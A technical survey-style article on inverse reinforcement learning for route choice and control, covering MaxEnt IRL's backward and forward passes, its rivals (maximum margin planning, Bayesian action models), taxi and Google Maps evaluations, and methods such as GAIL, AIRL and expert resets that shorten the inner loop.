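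Newton's method is much faster because it also uses the model's forecast of how minutes and turns vary together. It takes the weights from zero to −0.6 and −1.5 in one step and to within 0.01 of the answer in three, but each step still needs a new forecast.

Computing a new forecast for three routes takes three exponentials, but on a road network it requires an average over every path the driver could follow. If a trip passes 100 junctions, with two ways on from each that rejoin at the next, there are $2^{100}$ paths, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many for any computer to list. The learner instead has to work out how a driver with the current weights would behave at each junction, which is why *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this step as solving a planning problem.

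### The backward and forward passes

The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 avoids listing paths. Two routes that meet at a junction have the same possible continuations, so the algorithm adds up those continuations only once. Ziebart and colleagues put the rewards on states. When the rewards are on actions instead, the algorithm has four stages.

The backward pass computes $Z(s)$, the total weight of all paths from state $s$ to the destination, where a path's weight is the exponential of its reward. It sets $Z$ to 1 at the destination and then repeats

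$$Z(s,a) = e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,Z(s'), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a)$$

for $N$ sweeps, each of which takes in paths one step longer.

Next come the local action probabilities. The chance of taking an action is its share of the total weight:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{Z(s,a)}{Z(s)}$$

The forward pass starts with all the probability at the driver's starting point and pushes it through the network. If $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, then

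$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

Finally, the algorithm sums $D_t(s)$ over time to get the expected number of visits to each state. It then multiplies each state's expected visits by its features and sums over all states to get the expected feature counts.

Suppose again that the commuter first chooses between the main road and a turn-off, and after turning off chooses between the shortcut and the riverside road. When the reward weights are zero, every path has weight 1, so $Z$ counts the routes, 2 from the turn-off and 3 from the start. The commuter turns off with probability 2/3 and then picks each of the two roads half the time, so each of the three routes again has probability 1/3.

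At the fitted weights, $Z$ at the turn-off is 0.00032, the same as the main road's weight. The forward pass then reproduces the recorded 50%, 40% and 10%, and the gradient is zero.

In the version with 100 junctions, the backward pass adds two terms at each junction, 200 in all, where a list would need $10^{30}$.

### Cost and convergence

If any state can follow any other, each sweep of the backward pass covers every combination of state, action and next state. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a horizon of $N$ steps, the full pass takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|N$ operations. This number grows linearly with the horizon, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

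Road networks require far less computation than the formula suggests because each action leads to a single next segment. With Pittsburgh's 900,000 transitions and a horizon of 400 segments, one pass takes about 360 million elementary steps. That is manageable, but each gradient requires two passes, and the learner has to recompute the gradient after every change to the weights.

The inner calculation takes $N$ sweeps when the horizon is fixed. With discounting and no horizon, the soft Bellman equations have no last step to start from, so the planner repeats the sweeps until the values converge. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a hundredfold reduction can take about 460 sweeps. Route planning has neither a fixed horizon nor discounting, and the 2008 algorithm approximates an unlimited horizon with a long fixed one.

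In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) point out that standard gradient methods in the outer loop converge to the maximum-likelihood weights because the problem is convex. This requires correct expected features at each step. Their paper adapts the two passes to causal entropy. The main change is that the backward pass averages $\log Z$ over the possible outcomes of an action instead of averaging $Z$, while the forward pass stays the same.

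### What the 2008 algorithm gets wrong when outcomes are random

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision compute only approximate visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the algorithm predicts equal visits to all states, whatever their rewards. But the 2008 path formula gives more weight to paths that happen to pass through high-reward states, so the visits should be unequal.

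The path formula and the 2008 algorithm give different results for the even bet on +2 or −2. With a weight of 1 on winnings, the path formula gives a 78% chance of betting and winning, 1% of betting and losing, and 21% of playing safe, for expected winnings of 1.52. The 2008 algorithm also gives a 79% chance of betting, but its forward pass then uses the coin's real odds, so half the bets lose and expected winnings are zero.

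Snoswell and colleagues compute the exact frequencies by carrying rewards in both directions. A forward message $\alpha$ adds up the weights of all partial paths leading to a state, and a backward message $\beta$ adds up the weights of all continuations. The probability of a particular transition at a particular time is then

$$\frac{\alpha(s)\; T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)}\;\beta(s')}{Z}$$

They also derived the path formula without assuming that $Z$ is constant. Among the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the world's transition probabilities.

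This gives the formula a sounder mathematical basis, but it doesn't restrict the answer to distributions an agent could produce by choosing actions. For a gambler who accepts the bet half the time and wins half of those bets, the exact gradient still leads to a weight of zero on winnings. The 2008 algorithm's gradient is zero at every weight, as it is under the causal-entropy method. The 2008 algorithm's forward pass is correct for a causal-entropy policy, and the mistake was to combine it with the older path formula.

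The exact version nevertheless did better than the approximate ones in experiments. On FrozenLake, a 16-square grid where the agent often slips, Snoswell and colleagues learned rewards from 50 demonstrations and measured how much true value an agent loses by optimising the learned reward. The loss was 55 with exact gradients, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with its revision. They did not test the causal-entropy method, the usual choice when actions have random outcomes, so the result doesn't establish that the exact path model is better there.

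They also trained models on 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, using a network of 292,604 road segments. Training took about eight hours per model on a 24-core machine. The exact version predicted routes best, while the 2008 algorithm did much worse than always predicting the shortest route. They attribute the 2008 algorithm's poor performance to its approximate gradients. But transitions on a road map are deterministic, so the two versions should differ only in details such as how they treat starting points and trips of different lengths, and such a large gap between them is puzzling.

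When trips differ in length, handling them directly makes the exact algorithm's running time grow quadratically with the length of the longest trip. Snoswell and colleagues add a dummy state that pads shorter trips to that length, which reduces the growth to linear. This made learning about 10 times faster on the 16-square lake and about 100 times faster on a 64-square one.

### Continuous states

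Both passes need a table with an entry for each state. A robot arm has no natural list of states, because its joints can be at any angle and move at any speed. An arm with four links has four angles and four velocities, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 100 million states. A fifth link multiplies that by 100.

Optimal control provides an exact answer in the special case where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. The soft value of a state is then quadratic too, so the backward pass can update a small matrix at each step instead of a table. A system with eight state variables needs an 8×8 matrix.

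Ziebart and colleagues used this in 2010 to learn the costs of hovering a simulated helicopter from five imperfect flights of 100 steps each. The best controller for the learned costs performed at least as well on the true costs as the demonstrated flights.

Most systems aren't linear. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, handled known, deterministic but nonlinear dynamics by approximating $Z$ near each demonstration. Let $u$ be the list of all $d$ numbers that the demonstrator chose along the path, such as the torque on each joint at each moment. Let $g$ be the gradient of the path's total reward with respect to those numbers and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Then

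$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term penalises rewards under which small changes to the demonstration would have improved it. The second favours rewards that peak sharply at the demonstration, so that nearby alternatives are clearly worse. If there is only one number to choose and the reward is quadratic in it, the formula is exactly the normal distribution.

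This removes the full planning problem from the inner loop but ignores distant alternatives. The method could learn from how the commuter steers along the shortcut, but not from their choice of the shortcut over the main road. Levine and Koltun consider this partly an advantage, because the method can still learn from a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a badly chosen route.

### Reinforcement learning in the inner loop

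Both of these approaches use the transition probabilities or equations of motion, which are often unavailable. Without them, the learner has to find out what behavior a given reward leads to by running reinforcement learning, which means trying actions in the world or a simulator, observing the results and gradually improving a policy. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, call this a strange inversion because it puts a harder problem inside a presumably easier one.

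Reinforcement learning is harder than planning because a planner can evaluate an action without trying it, while a reinforcement learner has to find good actions by exploring. If exploration fails, the outer loop gets misleading evidence. Suppose the inner learner never discovers the commuter's shortcut. The expected number of turns is then zero whatever the weights are, so the gradient for turns stays at +0.4 and the turn weight rises at every update. The algorithm would infer a growing preference for awkward turns until the inner learner happened to try one.

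Wu and Choudhury study a similar difficulty in a tree with seven levels where only the actions along the leftmost path earn a high reward. With ten branches at each node, a random policy follows that path to the bottom at most once in a million attempts. The demonstrations show exactly where the path is, but a standard inner loop uses only the current reward.

One remedy adds the demonstrated transitions to the experience the inner learner trains on, and uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of states the expert visited. On four simulated walking and running tasks, this reached 70% of the expert's performance between 2.1 and 18 times faster than the standard method. This suggests the standard method spent much of its training time searching for behaviour that was already in the data. The remaining trials can still be expensive, especially on a physical robot that may damage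 itself.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) argues that alternating between reward and policy updates makes learning slow and unstable, even in newer methods that take only a few policy steps per reward update.

### What an approximate inner solution does to the gradient

The gradient's simple form depends on solving the planning problem exactly. Changing the weights changes the score of the features that the policy already collects, and it also changes which policy is best. Both changes can affect the planner's value, which includes the entropy bonus. At the exact soft-optimal policy, a small change of policy makes no first-order difference to this value, so only the change in score matters, and that depends only on the expected features. Reinforcement learning and planning with an approximate value function rarely find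 that policy, and without it the change of policy matters as well.

Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how the best policy changes with the reward and include that change in the gradient. This normally requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives. They prove that the matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters and is easier to estimate from sampled behaviour. But the proof assumes that the inner problem is solved exactly and that the policy class can represent the solution, so in practice their method is also an approximation.

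Some errors in the inner loop are random and tend to cancel out over many small steps. For example, a learner could estimate the expected features by simulating 100 of the commuter's trips. At zero weights, the estimated average number of turns would have a standard error of 0.047, not much smaller than the true gradient of 0.067, so a single step could go the wrong way.

Systematic errors don't cancel. Huang, Farahmand and colleagues, in *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation* (2015), replaced the exact backward pass with regression so that they could predict people's body movements from video, where each pose is a list of 819 numbers. The learner then stops at weights that make a "distorted" gradient zero. They bound the resulting loss, beyond the best achievable, by an expression of the form

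$$\frac{c_1}{\lambda n} + \frac{c_2\,\varepsilon}{\lambda\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and $\varepsilon$ combines the planning and sampling errors of the inner loop. More demonstrations shrink the first two terms but do not change the last, so extra data cannot make up for a poor planner.

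A good fit doesn't rule out such an error. Suppose the commuter's planner sets the turn-off's value to that of its best route alone, as the ordinary Bellman equation would, and then chooses between actions by the exponential rule. With this planner, weights of −0.69 per minute and −1.39 per turn reproduce the 50%, 40% and 10% exactly. The gradient is therefore zero, but the learned weights make an awkward turn equivalent to 2.0 minutes instead of 2.28.

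Small errors can also have large effects on the weights when features partly trade off. If the inner loop underestimates the expected number of turns by 0.01 per trip, the learner arrives at a turn weight of −1.63 instead of −1.83. An exact planner given the resulting weights would predict shares of 48%, 41% and 11%, so the error would barely affect forecasts of the commuter's present routes.

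## Exact planning on road networks: maximum entropy against its early rivals

On a road map, the backward and forward passes compute the exact expected features for any weights, but averaging over all routes this way takes much longer than finding the single best route with a navigation program. Two rival methods, both older than the 2008 paper, use only best routes, so the remaining question is whether the exact averages are worth the extra computation.

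### Margins and shortest-path searches

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to save engineers from setting the costs on an outdoor robot's map by hand. Their method learns the costs from example paths. It looks for weights that make the demonstrated route $\zeta_E$ beat every other route, and it demands a wider margin over routes that differ more from the demonstration:

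$$\theta\cdot f(\zeta_E) + \xi \;\ge\; \max_\zeta\big[\theta\cdot f(\zeta) + L(\zeta)\big]$$

The loss $L(\zeta)$ could be the number of road segments on $\zeta$ that the demonstrator did not use. The slack $\xi$ lets a demonstration fall short of its margin. The learner minimises the total penalty on the slack plus a penalty on large weights.

The inner loop is one shortest-path search per example. The learner adds the loss to the rewards, which makes roads that the demonstrator avoided more attractive. It finds the best route $\zeta^*$ under these altered rewards and moves the weights in the direction $f(\zeta_E) - f(\zeta^*)$. Apart from the penalty on large weights, this is the MaxEnt gradient with a single route in place of the average over all routes. On the Pittsburgh map, a standard search examines each of the 900,000 transitions at most once, while the MaxEnt backward pass with a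 horizon of 400 segments goes over all of them 400 times.

A learner that matches feature averages does as well as the demonstrator under every reward that is linear in the features. Ratliff and colleagues consider this a strong requirement if the aim is only to reproduce someone's routes, and their method doesn't assume that a true reward exists. Their method also works with very few examples. A planner learned to follow roads in a different region from a single path along the roads in a satellite image, and it learned to stay among the trees from a single path through the woods. They also prove that if some weights satisfy every margin, the average loss over a long series of planning problems shrinks towards zero.

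Ziebart and colleagues point out that this condition often fails because people are imperfect and maps leave out things that people respond to. In those cases, no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

The margin method fails badly on the second commuter, who takes the main road on 50% of trips, the shortcut on 40% and the riverside road on 10%. Suppose the loss is 1 for any wrong route. Raising the main road's reward relative to the other two reduces the slack on half the trips and increases it by the same amount on the other half, so the total slack stays the same. Every other change increases the total slack. Because large weights are penalized, the learner sets both weights to zero, which is the degenerate reward that the margin was meant to exclude.

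If the main road's share were 60%, the method would find useful weights, −0.5 per minute and −2 per turn, provided that the slack penalty is linear and the penalty on weights is weak. But it would find the same weights whether the other trips were mostly on the shortcut or mostly on the riverside road. MaxEnt would use the split between those two routes to estimate how much the commuter dislikes turns.

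### Choosing one junction at a time

The other rival does assign probabilities, but to actions rather than whole routes. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that a person in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally from then on, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the person's ability to choose well. On a road map, $Q^*$ is the reward of the best route that begins with a given turn. One shortest-path search outward from the destination computes these values for every junction.

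The learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on the observed actions, which suits a problem where many rewards fit those actions. The prior can also encode knowledge of the domain. If most states probably have negligible rewards, the prior can be concentrated near zero. If neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, as in an adventure game, the prior can correlate those rewards.

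Acting on such a distribution only requires planning for its average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for that reward minimises the expected loss over the whole distribution. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's.

Ziebart and colleagues object to the action model, not to the use of a prior, which would work equally well with MaxEnt. Their example has three equally good paths from A to B. At A, the driver chooses between path 3 and a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. MaxEnt gives each path a third of the trips. The two turns at A are equally good, so the action model gives each of them half the trips, and path 3 gets 50% while paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the way back from B, the roads branch in a different order, so the action model gives the same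 three paths different probabilities.

This problem is known as label bias. The model divides probability only among the options at each junction, so a path with many junctions loses probability at every one. The best path may not be the most likely. If path 1 is better than the other two by 0.1 units of reward, then with $\alpha = 1$ the model sends 52.5% of drivers towards paths 1 and 2, and 52.5% of those onto path 1. Path 1 therefore gets 27.6% of the trips, while path 3 gets 47.5%. Ziebart and colleagues add that fitting such a model can be a non-convex problem with several local optima.

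### Two routes that are nearly one

The 50/25/25 split is sometimes right. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider almost the same three paths, but two of them share nearly their whole length and separate only briefly before the destination. A driver would hardly regard those two as different routes, so 50/25/25 is a more sensible forecast than MaxEnt's equal thirds.

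MaxEnt makes this mistake because the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends only on their own rewards, regardless of which other routes are on the map. Suppose a new map shows the second commuter's shortcut as two near-identical variants, perhaps by including both sides of a small square. At the fitted weights, each variant is as likely relative to the main road as the whole shortcut was before. The shortcut's combined share rises from 40% to 57%, and the main road's falls from 50% to 36%, although nothing has changed for the commuter.

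Refitting the weights brings the shares back to 50%, 40% and 10% but distorts the inferred preferences. The turn weight goes from −1.83 to −2.53, so the commuter now appears willing to travel an extra 3.14 minutes to avoid an awkward turn, instead of 2.28.

The action model would handle Mai and colleagues' example correctly in only one direction. On the return trip, the two near-identical paths separate at the first junction, so each of the three paths gets a probability of one third.

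Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each route's weight by its total similarity to all the available routes, including itself:

$$P(\zeta) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} s(\zeta, \zeta')}$$

An isolated route keeps its full weight, while two exact duplicates each get half, so the commuter's shortcut returns to 40%. For partly similar routes, the weighting uses a bell-shaped function of the distance between two routes' features, with a width estimated from the available routes.

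They tested the idea on 77 people who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 participants saw two more good paths on the right. The standard model predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, and the similarity model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points because the group was small. The result is hard to reconcile with the standard model, but it would fit either the similarity model or a rule that discounts similar paths only partly.

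The evidence on inferring rewards is less clear. In simulations, each model did better when the demonstrations were generated from its own formula. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The arm has too many possible movements to list, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of them. With one demonstration and a small sample, the similarity correction usually made the inferred reward depend less on which movements the sample contained. With all 12 demonstrations, the correction made the inference less consistent, and Bobu and colleagues leave open which model was more accurate in that case.

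The choice of features also matters. A similarity measure based on travel time and number of turns would treat two routes on opposite sides of town as duplicates if they matched on both. For route choice, it seems more natural to measure how much road two routes share.

Mai and colleagues build overlap into the soft Bellman equations instead. They give each state its own scale $\mu(s)$, and the value of a junction becomes

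$$V(s) = \mu(s)\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\mu(s)\big)$$

With $\mu = 1$, this is ordinary MaxEnt, and a junction with two equally good continuations is worth 0.69 more than a junction with one. As $\mu$ approaches zero, this bonus disappears and the two continuations count as one. The action model gives no bonus at any junction, even when the roads beyond it are entirely different. Mai and colleagues learn the scales from data, using features such as the number of roads meeting at a junction. They used 1,832 taxi trips, a fifth of them for testing. The share of test trips that matched the predicted route for at least 90% of its length rose from 63.5% to 67.1%, a gain of about 13 trips.

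Transport economists had been dealing with overlapping routes for longer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews their many corrections. One approach distributes a flow of traffic over the road links instead of assigning probabilities to routes, so routes that share a link automatically share a variable.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared MaxEnt with both rivals on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model used the same 22 features to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

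| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, best route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

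MaxEnt did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the action model by only about two percentage points in near-complete matches, but it gave the actual route nearly three times the probability on average (a geometric average, since the table reports logarithms).

These probabilities have practical uses. To guess where a driver is heading after travelling from A to B, Ziebart and colleagues use Bayes' theorem:

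$$P(\text{dest}\mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(\text{dest})\,\frac{Z(B\to\text{dest})}{Z(A\to\text{dest})}$$

The ratio is small when the driver has moved away from a destination, because only poor routes to it remain. Maximum margin planning gives no probabilities, so it cannot be used for this calculation.

However, Ziebart and colleagues trained MaxEnt only on their restricted class of reasonably good paths. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* likens their approach to re-ranking the five or so candidates that a route service returns. Restricting the paths can also remove many of the near-duplicates that distort MaxEnt's forecasts, so part of the gain may come from a good list of candidates.

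### Two hundred million states

The 2024 Google Maps study kept the full set of routes but worked at a much larger scale, training on 110 million trips over a worldwide network of about 200 million states. The researchers divided the network into regions and learned a separate reward for each. They also compressed the road graph, which made training 2.7 times faster.

Receding Horizon Inverse Planning includes the three earlier methods as settings of one number, the horizon $H$. It first uses a shortest-path search to find the value of the best route from every junction to the destination. It then applies the soft Bellman update to these values $H$ times. The simulated driver starts from points along the recorded trip, makes $H$ random choices and follows the best route from there.

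With $H=0$ there are no random choices, and the algorithm reduces to maximum margin planning once the loss is added to the rewards. With $H=1$ it is the action model, because the driver compares turns by the best route that follows each one. As $H$ grows without limit, it becomes MaxEnt.

A finite horizon also avoids the infinite partition functions that circular routes can cause. MaxEnt's loss is provably finite when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards, excluding the destination, is below 1, and infinite when it is above 1. For the commuter circling the block, this eigenvalue is 0.89 with one-minute laps and 1.34 with half-minute laps. In practice, MaxEnt's loss sometimes jumped during training when rewards came close to zero.

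The researchers compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of car trips for which the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the route taken.

| Reward model | Margin planning | Action model | MaxEnt | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Linear, plus a free number for every road link | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
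| Neural network, plus a free number for every road link | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

For comparison, the fastest route was correct on 40.3% of trips, and Google's existing formula, which adds hand-tuned penalties to travel time, was correct on 42.7%.

Margin planning trails the other three planners with every reward model, by about three points or more in three of the four rows. With linear rewards it does slightly worse than the hand-tuned formula. The other three planners are within one point of each other in every row, while moving from the simplest reward to the richest adds almost five points. With the richest reward, receding horizon leads its nearest rival by 0.23 points for cars ($p = 0.051$) and 0.18 for two-wheelers ($p = 0.122$). The paper reports both leads as significant, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. All the methods were evaluated on the same trips,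 which makes these significance tests conservative.

The speed advantage is clearer. The most accurate linear model used a horizon of 10 and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. The researchers suggest that people may weigh many nearby options and plan only roughly beyond them, but a difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence for this.

The results also weaken the practical case against the action model. With the richest reward, MaxEnt predicts car routes slightly better, but the action model predicts two-wheeler routes better, at 55.5% against 54.9%. With linear rewards, the action model also assigns higher probability to the actual car routes, with an average log-probability of −3.93 against MaxEnt's −4.44, which reverses the Pittsburgh result. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but MaxEnt over all routes may spread probability across near-duplicates and detours that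 the Pittsburgh candidate list left out.

The final worldwide model raised the share of exactly matched car trips from 42.8% to 49.6%, a reported relative improvement of 15.9%. The reported 24.1% improvement for two-wheelers comes from the nine metropolitan areas, because worldwide data were not available. In those areas, a linear reward accounts for 2.8 points of the 7.6-point gain for cars, and the richer rewards account for the rest.

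Some of that gain comes from correcting the map rather than from learning what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave that segment a large positive reward, which improved the route. The reward offsets the map's error rather than reflecting a preference for that road.

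*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the model also produced improvements in live experiments with users, but gives no figures. The trips in the main study came from people using the app's navigation. Many of them were presumably following its suggestions, so the data partly reflect the old system's advice. That would favour the old routes in the comparison, but also makes the trips a less direct record of what drivers prefer.

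### What road networks cannot show

Road networks are known and deterministic, which removes most of the difficulties of the inner loop. It also makes the 2008 path formula and its causal correction equivalent, so taxi data cannot show which is better when outcomes are uncertain. A small difference between planners on a map is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare on a walking robot, whose learner may have to run reinforcement learning after every change to the reward.

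Both studies also tested their models on ordinary trips over the networks they had trained on. These tests measure prediction, but the main argument for learning a reward was that it would still work when circumstances change. The Google researchers tested this once, by training models in five cities and trying each in the other four. Accuracy fell in most cases, by up to 9.1 percentage points. The models may have learned local map errors and habits along with preferences that would hold elsewhere.

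Tran and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, found strong evidence that these methods can plan over large networks, but little evidence of how well they predict responses to real changes such as tolls and closures. Later work has extended the approach from routes to whole days of activity, using phone records and travel surveys, but has the same gap in evidence. This gap matters because drivers may avoid a tolled road for different reasons. They may dislike paying, have a child to drop off at school, not know about the road or be avoiding congestion. A flexible reward can fit the detour under any of these explanations, but how a driver responds when the toll changes depends on which one is true. If enough drivers respond, travel times also change, which a model of one driver on a fixed map cannot represent.

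## Methods that shorten or remove the inner loop

Without a model of the environment, a learner may need thousands of new trials each time the reward changes, and most of this work is wasted because the next update replaces the reward. Researchers have tried updating the reward before the policy is fully trained, starting trials in states the expert visited, learning values instead of rewards, and removing the inner loop. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and many of them don't recover a reward.

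### Updating the reward before the policy is finished

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the partition function from sampled paths. If a policy takes path $\zeta$ with probability $q(\zeta)$, then

$$Z = \sum_\zeta \exp R(\zeta) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp R(\zeta)}{q(\zeta)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp R(\zeta_j)}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

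Dividing by $q$, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for paths that the policy takes too often or too rarely. The sampling policy doesn't have to be optimal for the current reward, so in each round the learner can improve the policy a little, sample some paths, reweight them and update the reward. The reward can be a neural network.

The estimate of $Z$ is right on average but can be very noisy. Under the second commuter's fitted weights, 40% of trips should use the shortcut, but suppose the sampling policy uses it on only 1%. If exactly one of 100 sampled trips uses the shortcut, reweighting estimates its share of trips at about 40%. If two do, the estimate is about 57%, and if none does, which happens 37% of the time, it is zero. Guided cost learning reduces this noise by adapting the sampling policy to the current reward and adding the demonstrations to the samples.

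Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, replaces the likelihood with a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, is trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner takes a small step towards behaviour that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. Against a learner that splits its trips equally among the three routes, the odds that a trip is the commuter's are 50 to 33 for the main road, 40 to 33 for the shortcut and 10 to 33 for the riverside road. The learner therefore shifts trips from the riverside road to the other two. Once it matches the commuter, the odds are even on every route and the classifier gives all three the same score, so the learner has a good policy but the classifier no longer provides a reward that distinguishes the routes.

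Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, gets around this by writing the classifier's odds as $\exp(f)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the learner's own known probability. When the two match, $f$ is the logarithm of the commuter's share, which is −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30 for the three routes. These numbers differ from one another by the same amounts as the fitted rewards. In a longer sequence of choices, $f$ also reflects what each action leads to, so AIRL splits it into a reward and a correction for the change in value between states:

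$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The aim is for $g$ to hold only the reward. AIRL can be hard to train. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues left it out of the main comparison in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

Their own method keeps the maximum-likelihood objective and an explicit reward, but alternates between single updates to the policy and the reward. Each iteration evaluates the current policy under the current reward and improves it once by setting $\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp Q(s,a)$. It then samples one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory and updates the reward weights using the difference between the two trajectories' features.

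The risk is that the policy falls behind the reward. Zeng and colleagues show that the error $e_k$ in the policy's soft values obeys

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L\,\|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|$$

where $L$ measures how sharply values respond to the weights. Each policy step shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward step adds to it. With reward steps of constant size $\delta$, the error settles at no more than $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 times what a single reward step adds, so the reward has to move slowly. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a run of $N$ iterations, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. By this bound, halving the squared gradient takes four times as many iterations.

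When the reward is linear in its features, the algorithm approaches the best-fitting weights. For a neural network, it is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best fit. The proof assumes that the learner evaluates each policy exactly, but in practice the learner instead runs a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. The proof also requires every state to remain reachable under every policy, so it does not cover a road map where the car stays at its destination.

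The method did better in experiments than these conditions might suggest. One of its two versions scored highest among the learning methods compared on each of five simulated robots, given a single expert trajectory per robot. On a four-legged "ant", it scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert.

### Starting where the expert went

Taking smaller policy steps doesn't help a learner that can't find the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that on some problems with $|A|$ actions and a horizon of $T$ steps, the standard algorithms need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to bring their shortfall against the expert below half of the best achievable value. These problems resemble Wu and Choudhury's tree, where the learner has to find one rewarding path among all the branches.

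Swamy and colleagues use a simulator that can place the learner in any state the expert visited in the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't have to find those states by exploring. One of their algorithms works backwards from the expert's last step. It places the learner in states the expert reached at that step and picks a policy for it. At each earlier step, the learner again starts in the expert's states, tries an action, and then follows the policies already chosen for the later steps.

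The number of interactions needed for each backward step grows as $T^3|A|^2/\epsilon^2$, times a factor logarithmic in the number of candidate policies and rewards, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. With 100 steps and two actions at each step, $|A|^T$ is about $10^{30}$, while $T^3|A|^2$ is 4 million.

The learner trains only in states the expert reached. An early mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it may do badly for the remaining steps. With an average error of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, its total shortfall can reach $\epsilon T^2$, a bound that Swamy and colleagues prove is tight up to a constant. For an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps, that is a loss of 10 reward units, when each step is worth at most 1. A standard inner loop trains on the states the learner reaches, so its shortfall grows only in proportion to $T$.

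The loss isn't always that large, because each trial runs to the end. In one of their examples, the expert drives along the middle of three lanes, the top lane is just as good, and the learner's later policies sometimes drift down a lane. By running trials from the first state, the learner finds that moving up early is safer. A learner that only copied the expert's actions would never discover this.

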